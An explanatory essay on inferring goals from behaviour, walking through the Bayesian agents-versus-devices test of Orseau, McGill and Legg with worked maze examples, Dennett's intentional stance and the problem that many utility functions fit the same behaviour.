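# Fitting Utility Functions to Behaviour: The Agents-and-Devices Test and What Inferred Goals Reveal

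## What it means to fit a utility function to behaviour

Fitting a utility function to behaviour is a way of inferring goals from actions. An observer records what a system does, then searches for the goal that would best predict those actions if the system were pursuing it. The system can be a person, an animal, a robot or software. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists each have their own versions of the method.

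*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses the example of a yellow triangle in a grid maze with red, green, blue and magenta balloons. The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. On one run it goes straight to the magenta balloon. An observer who sees only the path has to weigh an agent description, in which the triangle mostly chooses actions that serve some goal, against a device description, in which it maps inputs directly to outputs, for example by reacting to whatever cell is in front of it. The triangle has no inner life that could settle the question, since the experimenter can dictate its moves. So the observer's answer is mainly a claim about the path and how well a goal predicts it.

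### The parts of the inference

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, state or history, with higher numbers for those the system prefers. When it assigns a number at each step, it is usually called a reward function. Under the hypothesis that the system is after the magenta balloon, the function assigns 1 to reaching that balloon and 0 to everything else.

The environment is the rule for what happens next, given what has happened so far. In the maze, it covers the walls, the balloons and the effect of each move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The best policy can be worked out from a utility function and an environment, but in the maze the calculation must also penalise delay, because a triangle that takes a detour would otherwise still earn the full reward of 1. Orseau and colleagues therefore multiply rewards by a discount factor below 1 for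 each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a balloon reached on the tenth move is worth about 0.39 at the start and one reached on the twelfth about 0.31, so the best policy takes the shortest route.

The rest is probability. Before looking at the path, the observer lists the utility functions that will count as possible goals (the candidate set) and gives each a weight (the prior). The likelihood of a goal is the probability that its pursuit would have produced the observed actions. Bayes' rule combines them:

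$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g}P(\text{actions}\mid g)\,P(g)}$$

Here is an invented example, small enough to do by hand. A corridor runs upwards and has two junctions. At the lower junction, a green balloon lies to the left and a red one to the right. At the upper junction, a magenta balloon lies to the left and a blue one to the right. The triangle starts just below the lower junction and moves up, up, left. Suppose a triangle pursuing a balloon makes the best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three moves with probability 1/30. Each balloon has a prior probability of one quarter of being the target.

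| Candidate goal | Best moves, out of 3 | Likelihood | Log loss | Probability after the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta | 3 | 0.729 | 0.32 | 96.2% |
| Blue | 2 | 0.027 | 3.61 | 3.6% |
| Red | 1 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Green | 1 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to the observed actions. Lower is better, and losses add across steps, whereas probabilities multiply into tiny numbers. The hypothesis that the triangle moves at random, with probability 1/4 for each direction, has a log loss of 4.16 on this path. The blue hypothesis has a lower loss even though the triangle turned away from the blue balloon at the only junction where its direction mattered, so beating chance is weak evidence for an inferred goal.

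Orseau and colleagues report that, for the run to the magenta balloon in the actual maze, the agent description had a log loss of 11.31 and the device description had a log loss of 18.16. The gap of 6.85 means that the agent description gave the path roughly 940 times the probability that the device description did.

### From goals to actions: two choice models

The 0.9 in the example was arbitrary, but the observer needs some figure like it, because if they assumed the agent pursued its goal flawlessly, a single wrong step would reduce that goal's likelihood to zero. A choice model is the assumed link between an agent's goal and its actions, including how errors occur.

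The simpler of the two common ones is epsilon-greedy. The system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. In the version that Orseau and colleagues use, where *A* is the set of available actions and *A\** the set of best ones,

$$\pi(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{|A^*|} & \text{if } a \text{ is in } A^*\\[2ex] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|-|A^*|} & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

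An observer rarely knows the error rate ε. One can average over all its values from 0 to 1 with equal weight, as Orseau and colleagues do for most of their paths. In the corridor, this lowers the probability of magenta from 96% to 84%, because three moves are not much evidence when the error rate is also uncertain.

Epsilon-greedy cares only about which action is best. Missing by a little and missing by a mile are equally likely. The softmax model grades the errors instead: the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility *Q*,

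$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the system gets closer to always choosing the best action. In a maze where each step earns a reward of −1 until the goal is reached, a step in the wrong direction typically lowers the total reward by 2, 1 for the step and 1 for undoing it. If one available move is good and three are bad in this way, the probability of the good move is 95% at β = 2 and 48% at β = 0.5.

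The value of β that fits best depends on which goals the observer allows. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used softmax to model how people infer the goals of a moving dot. When their model allowed only one fixed goal per path, it matched people's judgements best at β = 0.5, because it had to treat every detour as noise. When the goal could change along the way, the best value for the same paths and judgements rose to 2.0, because the model could treat a detour as a change of goal.

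### When a goal description earns its place

Fitting a utility function presupposes that it makes sense to look for a goal, and here the method draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system. In the physical stance, one predicts from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that the system will do what it was built to do, which is how people predict an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Utility-fitting expresses the intentional stance mathematically, with a utility function for the desires, a model of the environment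 for the beliefs, and a choice model for the rationality.

Orseau and colleagues use three examples from Dennett to show when the intentional stance is useful, leaving aside the design stance. One is a thrown stone, which follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground explains where it lands but not the curve. Adding a desire to follow parabolas would cover the curve, but Newton's laws explain it better.

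At the other end is a game-playing computer, for which they substitute the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network maps a board position to a move, and it plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. So a goal description can be natural even for a purely reactive system. To predict moves from that description, however, the observer also has to know which moves tend to win. Even then the prediction is coarse. Dennett notes that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have anything to recommend them, so an observer who knows the player's goal can rule out most moves but can't tell which of the rest the player will choose.

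The thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally short and predict the same behaviour. The device description is "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "Keep the temperature close to the setting". A criterion in Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* helps to explain the tie. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and "it is looking for food" states what these episodes have in common, which a physiological account is unlikely to reveal. A thermostat has one input and one switch, so there is almost nothing for the goal to unify. Dennett adds that the same mechanism could control a water tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its "beliefs" to room temperature. If the thermostat also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job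 of buying its own fuel, the agent description would start to work better than the device description.

Dennett also raises the objection that we could attribute beliefs and desires even to a lectern. If it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there, we can predict that it will stay put, and we will always be right. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the desire to fit. Utility-fitting can go wrong in the same way, because a function that rewards exactly the recorded actions will fit any record (one case of a wider non-uniqueness). The first protection is to fix the set of candidate functions before looking at the data.

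Dennett thinks this does not make goals a matter of taste. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well the stance predicts behaviour is an objective fact. The formal version partly supports this view. Anyone who computes the log loss with the same candidate set, priors and choice model gets the same number, but an observer's choice of these depends on their knowledge and limits.

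### Two ancestries

Economists had the idea first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what consumers buy rather than on satisfactions that nobody can observe. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The main requirement is that the shopper be consistent, so they should not buy the second basket at other prices if they can still afford the first.

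John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the approach to risk in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They proved that a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function if their preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries; if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C; no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides the choice; and mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse the ranking. Utilities can then be measured on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome, such as getting nothing, to 1 for the best, such as a magenta balloon. If someone is indifferent between the blue balloon for certain and a 70% chance of the magenta one (with nothing otherwise), blue has a utility of 0.7.

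The theorem shows that coherent preferences can be written as a utility function, but it does not require the chooser to store, compute or consult one. The 0.7 is the observer's summary of a pattern of choices. In the maze, a program that searches for the shortest path and a table that lists one move for each cell could produce identical runs, and every utility function would then fit both equally well. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett similarly distinguishes the empirical claim that behaviour shows a belief-and-desire pattern from the separate empirical claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it.

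The second origin of this idea is in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm is given a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it, which assume optimal behaviour. They had in mind using them to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

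People seem to do something similar without being taught. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, stopping each one before the dot reached a goal. Participants' ratings of how likely each goal was closely matched the Bayesian calculation, with a correlation of 0.97 for the model in which goals can change. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely.

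The 0.97 slightly overstates the support for the theory, because a crude rule, "the goal is whatever it last moved towards", reached 0.96. The theory and the rule gave different predictions mainly on trials where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not, and on those trials people used the whole path. The gap widened slightly, to 0.95 against 0.91, in a second experiment where participants made judgements about earlier points on the path. Participants in both experiments were told that they were watching intelligent aliens heading for goals, so the results are evidence about how people decide which goal a thing has, with almost no bearing on how they decide that it has one.

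### Four separate questions

That gap in the evidence is an example of a general problem. The claim that a system's behaviour fits a utility function can answer several questions, and evidence that supports one answer often gives little support to the others.

- Is a goal description useful at all? The comparison here is with a device description, as in the contest between 11.31 and 18.16.
- Which goal is it? In the corridor the contest was magenta against blue, and a device description never entered into it.
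- How strongly does the system pursue the goal? On another run in the maze, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have done. The agent description still won, so a system can count as an agent while pursuing its goal rather badly.
- Does the goal hold elsewhere? Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in new situations and under changed constraints. For the triangle, the obvious check is to move the magenta balloon and see whether the path follows.

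## Testing whether a system is better described as an agent or a device

The corridor calculation could not have returned "no goal", because its four probabilities added up to 100% and each assumed that a balloon was the target. It would have assigned a favourite balloon even to a marble rolling along the same path. To test whether a goal description is useful at all, an observer needs to compare it with a goal-free description that could turn out to be better. Baker and colleagues had named this problem as a possible extension of their maze work. Orseau and colleagues took it up by comparing a family of hypotheses about goals with a family of hypotheses without goals.

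*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) had already applied Bayes' rule to a similar question. Preference utilitarianism holds that we ought to satisfy preferences, so stating it exactly requires saying which physical objects have preferences and what those preferences are. The paper uses cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, where any pattern of cells might count as an agent. The probability that a pattern has a given utility function depends on how simple the function is, and on how likely an approximately rational chooser would have been to pick that pattern to maximise the function. If many other patterns would do equally well, the chooser is less likely to have picked this one. The method therefore gives a low probability to a pattern having the goal of raising entropy, since entropy rises almost everywhere anyway.

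Oesterheld uses constant utility functions to represent patterns without goals. These functions assign every history the same value, so having no goal is treated as one more possible goal. The 2018 agents-and-devices test instead describes systems without goals using a separate family of hypotheses, called devices, which has its own predictions.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

To run the test, an observer must already have picked out a system and be able to record its inputs and outputs at each time step.

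1. The observer lists possible devices. A device is any rule that takes the inputs and outputs so far and gives a probability to each possible next output. Each device gets a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. The observer also needs a candidate set of goals with prior weights, as in the corridor. The epsilon-greedy choice model turns each goal into a rule that gives probabilities to actions, so it can compete with the devices.
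3. Within each family, the observer takes the weighted average of the probabilities that its members gave to the recorded actions. These averages are the two mixtures, $M_d$ for devices and $M_g$ for agents.
4. Each mixture starts with a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule does the rest.

In symbols, with *a* for the recorded actions and *x* for the inputs:

$$M_d=\sum_d w_d\,P(a\mid x,d),\qquad M_g=\sum_u w_u\,P(a\mid x,u),\qquad P(\text{agent}\mid a,x)=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

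The averaging matters because a large family will nearly always contain some member that fits. A device that predicts every move perfectly but had a prior weight of one in a million adds only a millionth to the probability its mixture gives the record. But however long the record gets, a mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of one of its members by more than ln(1/weight), which is 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. The prior weights therefore matter less as the record grows. The same sums give a probability for each goal or device, so an observer who runs the test also learns which goal is likeliest.

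For the agents there is still the unknown error rate ε. Suppose the record has *T* moves, of which *T*⁺ were best for the goal *u* and *T*⁻ were not. Giving equal weight to all values of ε between 0 and 1 leads to an integral with a known answer:

$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{T^+}\varepsilon^{T^-}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{T^+!\;T^-!}{(T+1)!}=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

The likelihood of the whole record under goal *u* is then

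$$P(a\mid x,u)=\left(\prod_{\text{best moves}}\frac{1}{|A^*_k|}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other moves}}\frac{1}{|A|-|A^*_k|}\right)\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $|A^*_k|$ is the number that tie for best at move *k*. The two products cover the choice among equals: if two routes are equally short, the goal can't predict which one the system will take, and the move costs a factor of 2. The last part is the price of not knowing ε. It has a simple reading. With *T* moves there are *T* + 1 possible counts of best moves, from none to all, and the formula treats each count as equally likely and then shares its probability among all the orders in which those best moves could have come.

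### Devices and agents in the maze

In the experiments, a device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell directly ahead in that direction. There are six kinds of cell (wall, empty, and the four balloon colours) and four possible last moves, which makes 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one move to each context, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. One of these keeps going in the same direction until it meets a wall and then turns left.

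Orseau and colleagues also allow for noise. In each context the device has some unknown set of probabilities for the four moves, and before seeing any data the observer treats all such sets as equally likely. Averaging over them gives another closed form:

$$M_d=\prod_{c}\frac{3!\;\prod_{i=1}^{4}T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

Here $T_c$ is the number of visits to context *c*, and $T_{c,i}$ is the number of times that move *i* followed. The formula can also be read as a prediction of each move in turn. If the triangle has visited a context $T_c$ times so far and moved up on $T_{c,i}$ of those visits, the probability that it moves up next time is $(T_{c,i}+1)/(T_c+4)$. Each move has probability 1/4 on the first visit to a context, and the device description improves with every visit after that.

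The agent side is much smaller. It has four goals, one for each balloon, each weighted one quarter. The experimenters picked these goals by hand and solved the maze once in advance for each goal, so they knew the best moves from every position.

These families stand in for far larger ones. In the general version of the theory, the devices are all computable rules. Any agent then also counts as a device, because a program that looks up a goal and plans how to reach it is itself a computable rule from inputs to outputs. Each rule's prior weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. This is Solomonoff's prior, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Describing an agent as a device adds only the fixed length of the planning code, which limits how strongly the test can ever favour the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior with the speed prior,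 which also penalises long computations and so gives less weight to devices that plan. They then have to penalise agents too, because otherwise every system might look like an agent. The maze experiment uses none of this, since its devices have only 24 contexts, too few to encode a planner.

### Ten moves by hand

An invented example shows how the test reaches its verdicts. The triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move for reaching the magenta balloon. The magenta hypothesis treats the 11 possible counts of best moves, from 0 to 10, as equally likely, and there is only one way to get all ten right, so it gives the path a probability of 1/11. Multiplying by the hypothesis's weight of one quarter gives 1/44. The small contributions from the other three balloons can be left out.

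Now suppose the triangle was in the same context every time and made the same move every time, as in a long straight corridor. There are 286 ways to divide ten moves among four directions, and the device formula makes each division equally likely. Only one sequence has all ten in one direction, so the device mixture gives the path a probability of 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is

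$$\frac{1/44}{1/44+1/286}=\frac{286}{330}\approx 0.87$$

Both descriptions fit the path perfectly by the end, but the agent description scores higher because its initial predictions were better. Before the first move, each goal hypothesis gives a best move a probability of 1/2, while the device description gives each direction 1/4. For the second move, the probabilities are 2/3 and 2/5. Uncertainty about which of the four balloons is the target reduces the agent description's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

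The result changes when the path has turns. Suppose the context is the same each time, but the triangle moves up five times and right five times because that is the way to the balloon. Every move is still the only best one, so the probability of the moves under the agent mixture stays at 1/44. Under the device mixture, it drops to 1/72,072. A five-five split is still one of 286 possible splits, but 252 different sequences have that split, and nothing in the context indicates when to go up and when to go right. The probability of "agent" rises above 0.999. The triangle's different responses to the same local scene are evidence of a goal because the balloon's location explains them.

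The example slightly understates how well the devices in the experiments can explain a path, because they also respond to the last move. If the path is a staircase, the triangle goes right after every up and up after every right. There are then two contexts with five consistent responses each, so the probability of the path under the device description is 1/56 × 1/56, or 1/3,136. That is 23 times higher than without the remembered move, and the probability of "agent" falls back to 0.986.

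### Six paths

Orseau and colleagues made the triangle follow six paths and calculated the log loss of each mixture.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 moves, where 36 suffice | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
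| Changing goal on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 (92.1 if goals can't change) | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Circling is among the easiest behaviours to explain as a device's. Four contexts visited six times each, always with the same response, would give a loss of 17.7, which is close to the reported figure. Pursuit of a balloon doesn't explain the circle, since the triangle keeps undoing any progress it makes towards one.

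The perfect run to the magenta balloon has an agent loss of 11.3. If each of thirty moves were the only best one, the loss would be just 4.8, mostly because the error rate is unknown. The remaining 6.5 presumably comes from open areas of the maze, where two moves are often equally good and each such choice adds 0.69.

The long route to the blue balloon is more informative, because it tests whether a goal description still fits when the triangle makes mistakes. Since a wrong step usually wastes two moves, the 30 surplus moves suggest about 15 errors in 66 moves, so the triangle still made a best move more than three times out of four. Orseau and colleagues attribute the result to how hard that balloon is to reach at all, which makes up for the detours. Their model treats these errors as random, although real agents often make systematic ones.

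With the wall-turning path, the result depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues note that one may be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", and that the temptation fades once somebody points out the simple rule that generates the path. But the agent mixture had no way of expressing that goal. It contained four balloons, and the path leads to none of them. The gap of 25 shows that a reactive rule predicts the path far better than the pursuit of a balloon does. How a goal of avoiding walls would have scored against the same rule is an open question. (The published table also gives a figure of 17.2 where the two losses differ by 25.5, though the device description wins overwhelmingly on either number.)

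### Allowing a change of mind

Baker and colleagues begin their paper with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or finished one errand and started the next.

To let goals change, Orseau and colleagues borrow a technique from data compression, where the best predictor for one stretch of a file may be a poor one for the next. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, had used it to improve an established compression algorithm by averaging over a larger class of models at no extra cost in the long run. In the maze, the models are the four goals. At time *t*, the switching prior gives a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to a change of goal and *t*/(*t* + 1) to carrying on. The weight of each goal after a move is

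$$w_{t+1}(u)=\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{w_t(u)\,P(a_t\mid u)}{\sum_v w_t(v)\,P(a_t\mid v)}+\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{4}$$

The first term is ordinary Bayesian updating, slightly scaled down. The second divides the remaining weight equally among the goals, so no goal's weight ever falls to zero. After 20 moves, even a goal that has looked very unlikely throughout keeps a weight of at least 1/84, about 1.2%, and can recover within a few moves once the triangle starts moving toward it.

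If the goal never changes, this flexibility adds a loss of at most ln(*t* + 1), which is only 3.4 after 30 moves. Each change of goal adds a further penalty, about 4.4 at move 20, which keeps the agent mixture from fitting every zigzag with a new goal. The technique didn't combine well with the closed form for ε, so for this path Orseau and colleagues instead averaged over 50 evenly spaced error rates, which took 50 times as much computation.

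In the experiment, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The switching mixture assigns high probability to the new target only after the triangle has entered the middle corridor. With switching, the agent description's loss is 34 lower than the device description's. Without it, the agent loss is 92.1, which is 28 higher than the device loss. So whether this triangle counts as an agent depends on whether "agent" includes things that change goals. One could object that only the agent description was allowed to switch. A device could also follow one rule for a while and then another, but the device mixture has no simple way to represent that. Nobody ran the comparison with a switching device, but the gap of 34 is probably too large for it to reverse the result, since the device would still need a simple rule for each half of the path.

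### The random walk and the missing baseline

For 100 random moves, the test assigns a probability of 0.92 to "device". The device loss is lower by about 2.5, and the test correctly converts that difference into this probability.

But giving each direction a probability of one quarter at every move predicts this path better than either description. The loss is 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, compared with 141.6 and 144.1. (The published counts for this path add up to 99 moves, which would lower the uniform loss to 137.2.) If uniform guessing is added to the test as a third hypothesis, with the same prior weight as the other two, its posterior probability is about 95% and the device description's is roughly 5%.

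Each mixture does contain something like a random mover. An agent with an error rate of ε = 0.75 picks all four directions equally often wherever a single move is best, and one with ε = 0.5 does so wherever two moves tie. Orseau and colleagues report a best-fitting value of around 0.6 for this path, which is between the two. But both mixtures put most of their weight on more definite patterns, and that weight is wasted on a path with no pattern. The 0.92 means only that the device mixture wasted slightly less.

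The test therefore only compares the two descriptions with each other. A high probability for "agent" or "device" can mean that one description is good, or that both are bad and one is worse. Comparing their losses with the loss from uniform guessing separates these cases, at least for paths of known length. For 25 moves in a circle, guessing has a loss of 34.7. The device description's loss is about half that, and the agent description does worse than guessing, so the "device" verdict is solid. For the 66-move detour, guessing has a loss of 91.5, and both descriptions do better, the agent description by nearly 20, so that run does show some pursuit of the blue balloon. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds in this correction by subtracting the score of uniform guessing from the score of the goal.

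### Which of Dennett's stances is a device?

Orseau and colleagues present devices as the formal counterpart of the physical stance and set the design stance aside. It seems they should instead have matched devices to the design stance and set the physical stance aside. As Dennett (1971) points out in *Intentional Systems*, only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, because the design stance assumes that each part works as designed.

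A table with entries like "wall ahead, last moved up: go left" is a design-stance description. It contains no physics, so it could describe a wheeled robot, a computer program or a well-trained mouse, but it couldn't predict what the robot would do if a wheel came off. The general definition of a device also allows physical-stance descriptions, since a physics simulation is a rule from past to future, but none appears in the maze.

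The mathematics is the same under either name, but the choice of name affects how to read the word "device". Design-stance predictions rest on function, which Dennett calls purpose-relative. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns at every wall was built for a purpose, yet the test would still classify it as a device. The verdict therefore means that the observer can predict the behaviour from a rule without mentioning any purpose. It doesn't mean that the behaviour is purposeless, even though Orseau and colleagues describe their wall-turning path as typical of a reactive system that acts without purposes.

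If anything, the relabelling makes the test more relevant. In 1971, Dennett recommended treating the best chess computers as rational opponents because they had become so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves from the program. A player at the board could not realistically trace the electrical signals either. In such cases, the practical alternative to attributing a goal is describing how the system works, and the test provides that description.

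### A verdict for a particular observer

The subtitle of the 2018 paper is *A Relative Definition of Agency*, and Orseau and colleagues mean it. They regard the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of description. Dennett had likewise defined an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempts to predict it. The ten moves in the straight corridor, which gave 0.87, show how much hangs on each choice:

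- An observer who starts with a 10% probability that the triangle is an agent, instead of 50%, ends up at 42%.
- An observer who allows 400 equally likely goals instead of four ends up at 6%, if none of the extra goals fits the path.
- An observer whose devices respond to the triangle's exact position, instead of the cell ahead, is back above 99.9%. Every position on the path is new, so the device description never gets beyond blind guessing. If the triangle repeats the path ten times, though, the same device description gives each move of the next run a probability of 79%.

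The last case shows a weakness in the experiments. The agent hypotheses use the full map and the triangle's position, while the device hypotheses use only one cell and one remembered move. The agent description may therefore do better partly because the path depends on more than the cell ahead, which would also be true if the triangle followed a memorised route.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point beyond priors. They argue that anyone who calls something an agent has already made four commitments: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The yellow triangle, whose moves the experimenter dictates, illustrates the first two. If the boundary encloses only the triangle, the source of its actions lies outside the system.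 Including the experimenter gives the system a goal, which is to produce a demonstration for a paper. The 2018 test doesn't address these commitments, because it starts from a system that somebody has already marked out.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that such measures show how well a modelling framework fits a system but can't reveal an objective property of the system, and that people who probe for intentional behaviour will find some. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools, provided the assumptions are stated openly.

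Relativity may not be so damaging, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and physicists still measure it. But physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and agency does not yet have them. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, and leave even the mathematical definition of an agency frame to future work. Until conversion rules exist, two observers who get 0.87 and 0.06 from the same ten moves can explain why they differ but have no formula for reconciling their answers. They can still predict the next ten moves and compare losses.

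*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is inadequate for judging agency, because circumstances can keep a system from doing what it otherwise could, and because systems that behave alike may work very differently inside. The straight corridor is a mild example of the first problem. A triangle with an elaborate plan and a triangle that always goes forward would leave the same record there, and the 0.87 would apply to both. As for the second problem, someone who only wants to predict the triangle can ignore its internal workings as long as the conditions stay the same. If the conditions change, the two triangles may behave differently.

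McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, question whether the two families are rivals. They treat a mechanistic description and a description in terms of goals and beliefs as two kinds of explanation that can both be right about the same behaviour, as with AlphaGo's policy network. If so, "the probability that the system is an agent" is a misleading name for the test's result. It is safer to read the number as a comparison of how well two descriptions, with fixed prior weights, predicted one record of behaviour.

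McGregor and colleagues also prove a result that they present as a challenge to the 2018 approach. In their framework, an observer attributes to the system both a goal and beliefs about its environment, and asks whether the system acts optimally given the two. They show that every deterministic behaviour is the unique optimum for some combination of goal and beliefs. To construct one, they attribute to the system the belief that any deviation from what it actually does would destroy all hope of success. A triangle running in circles would then count as a perfectly rational agent that believes it must keep circling to succeed. So an observer can't detect agents by asking whether some goal and set of beliefs would make the behaviour optimal.

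McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such an attribution fruitful, and they say their framework cannot yet rank natural attributions above silly ones. The 2018 test ranks them through its prior weights. The theorem makes no difference in the maze because none of the four balloons rewards circling. If the observer had admitted every possible utility function, the choice between "agent" and "device" would have depended on the prior weight of the functions that reward circling.

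## Why many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and what narrows them down

A function that rewards circling is easy to write. It gives the triangle 1 point whenever it makes the next move of its circle and 0 points otherwise. The same recipe works for any policy: after every possible history, give 1 to the action that the policy would take and 0 to the rest. The policy then earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal. (Where a run can end early, the function should also pay nothing after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise a system might depart once just to keep the run going and collect more.)

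Any behaviour is optimal under some utility function, and usually under infinitely many. This is the many-utility-function problem. Some of these functions just reward the exact actions that were observed, and an observer can discount them by penalising complexity. Others are about as simple as the goal one would naturally name, and more observation in the same setting won't distinguish them from it.

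### What it costs to copy a path into a goal

Under a goal that rewards exactly the moves in the triangle's 25-move circle, each move is the only best one, and the path has a log loss of ln 26, or about 3.3. The device description had a log loss of 18.0. An observer who invented this goal after watching the run would put the odds at about 2.5 million to one in favour of the triangle being an agent.

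Had the observer listed the candidates beforehand, this goal would have been one of 4²⁵, because nothing yet singled out those 25 moves. Its small share of the prior adds 25 × ln 4, or 34.7, to the loss, which puts the agent description far behind. Near misses, meaning goals that reward almost the same path, help a little, and the total has an exact value. A goal that agrees with a path of *T* moves in *k* places gives that path a probability of

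$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}3^{T-k}}$$

and there are $\binom{T}{k}3^{T-k}$ such goals. Each *k* from 0 to *T* therefore contributes 1/(*T* + 1), and the contributions add up to 1. Dividing by the number of goals leaves 4⁻ᵀ, which is the probability under uniform guessing. Taken together, the path-copying goals predict no better than a blind guess.

Counting bits leads to a similar conclusion, and it also covers the universal version of the test, in which each extra bit of program halves the prior weight. Writing down one move out of four takes two bits, so an arbitrary 25-move path takes 50, whether a device outputs the path or a utility function rewards it. Any device program can be turned into a utility function by adding a line of code that returns 1 when the action matches the program's output. That line has a fixed length, so the resulting utility function is a few bits longer than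 the device program.

A device can in turn contain a universal interpreter, which is planning code that works for any goal. So if the agent and device hypotheses both use a simplicity prior and the system acts deterministically, the lengths of the wrapper and the interpreter limit how strongly the test can favour either hypothesis, however long the record of behaviour (apart from a slowly growing penalty for the unknown error rate).

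Orseau and colleagues instead propose a speed prior, which penalises each doubling of a device's running time about as much as one extra bit of program length. The interpreter's penalty depends on how hard the planning is. A device that tries every sequence of 30 moves must check 4³⁰ sequences, which adds 60 bits, the same as writing out 30 moves directly. A sensible shortest-path algorithm might need a few thousand steps in a small maze, which adds only about 12 bits.

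Agents incur no penalty for the time they spend planning, which opens a loophole. For a 50-bit device that computes for a million steps, the time penalty adds about 20 bits, making 70 in total. Encoding the device inside a utility function removes those 20 bits, so the agent description wins. The same would happen with any sufficiently slow device, whether or not a goal was a natural way to describe it. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest giving a utility function of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The encoded version then has a penalty of at least 100 bits, compared with 70 for the original device, which closes the loophole in this case.

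The doubling looks ad hoc, since the theory gives no reason to choose a factor of 2 and Orseau and colleagues offer it only as an example. It also penalises goals that don't just copy the path. If "reach the magenta balloon" took ten bits to write, doubling would add 6.9 to its log loss, slightly more than the 6.85 by which the agent description beat the device description on the straight run to that balloon. The device loss would also change under the speed prior, so this only compares sizes. The maze experiments can't show whether the correction works, because none of their four hand-picked goals was a path-copying function.

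A less arbitrary rule would penalize agents for their planning time too. But then a device with a planner inside it would again score only a fixed number of bits worse than the agent description. The agent description's advantage seems to depend on an observer who can easily work out what serves a goal, as people can in a small maze. That fits the idea that agency is relative to an observer, but it means that no prior over programs can decide between the two descriptions by itself.

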